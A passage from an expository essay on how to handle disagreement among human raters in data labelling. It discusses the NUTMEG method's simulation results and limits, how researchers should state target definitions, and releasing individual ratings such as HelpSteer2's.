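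Even with thousands of raters, the method would have the same identification problem as the others. For the budget comment, which six raters perceive at 0.9 and four at 1.4, it would estimate a shared value of 1.1, with personal deviations of −0.2 and +0.3. That result doesn't show that 0.9 is the target. If all ten raters counted the picture, the data would seem to show a single clear answer. Asking raters to review their own labels would not help either, because someone who sincerely counts the picture will probably approve the same label two months later.

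Chew and colleagues accept that their framework cannot settle the ethical question. They say that designing a labelling task means deciding "which kinds of human variation to suppress, and which to measure". Their advice on stable differences between raters depends on that decision, so they recommend correcting the differences if the researcher assumes one truth and keeping them if the researcher assumes many.

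### Keeping group differences while removing noise

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a compromise that keeps disagreement between groups but removes careless answers. The researcher first assigns every rater to a group. The method assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that a rater either gives that label or "spams", which means answering from habit regardless of the item. It then estimates the groups' labels and each rater's spam rate together.

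In a simulation, 150 raters were split into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, and each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes each item has one true label. The simulated raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so real raters would be harder to model.

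Small groups need many more labels per item. With five labels per item, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of raters. For a group that made up 10%, it did not reach that accuracy even with 15 labels per item. Both designs give an average of 1.5 labels per item from the smaller group, but about a fifth of items would get no labels from the 10% group. Recruiting raters directly from the group would be more efficient than buying more labels from everyone.

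Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on real ratings to predict how different demographic groups would answer. NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions for politeness than the alternatives, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers suggest that disagreements about offensiveness did not follow demographic lines.

NUTMEG cannot distinguish a legitimate difference from an unwanted one. Suppose the researcher's definition excludes the profile picture, but most older raters count it and most younger raters ignore it. If the researcher groups raters by age, NUTMEG treats both groups' labels as true, and an older rater who ignores the picture will seem careless despite following the researcher's definition. If the researcher groups the same people by gender, and most men and most women count the picture, NUTMEG will tend to treat everyone who ignores it as unreliable.

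### Limits on the researcher's choice

No statistical method can determine which part of a rater's definition is unwanted. Researchers should state the target before collecting labels, so that their choice is easier to check and challenge. Otherwise they could always report zero bias by declaring afterwards that the raters' average was the target.

A published definition should list the features that count, those that do not, and the reasons for excluding them. The site should also be able to apply it. If a rule permits a slur only among members of a group, the site has to know who belongs to that group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* opposes predicting authors' identities because this would support surveillance. A site that agrees has to look for other evidence, such as whether authors aim the word at themselves, and accept some mistakes.

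*The Consensus Trap* recommends that raters help write the guidelines and that projects keep a log of discretionary decisions. This could expose gaps in the definition that the researcher missed. It also gives raters a way to object to the definition instead of quietly replacing it with their own.

Keeping individual labels lets other people combine them differently. The preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally contained only the average of five ratings, but its developers later released the separate ratings. Such openness is uncommon. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found developers of major language models almost stopped describing their raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. But Fleisig and colleagues warn that releasing more detail can threaten raters' privacy, and that collecting more opinions from minority groups can burden those groups without benefiting them. Individual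 labels also cannot show a weight that every rater shares, so a project still needs matched items to detect it.

Finally, researchers can report their results under more than one definition. A site could publish how many posts it would remove under each of the three targets for the reclaimed slur. If most decisions stayed the same, moderators could concentrate on the posts where they changed. In the jury example, 86% of classifications stayed the same when the jury changed. But if one team writes all the definitions, the definitions may share an assumption that nobody on the team has questioned. Asking a critic of the project to write one of them would make the comparison a stronger test.
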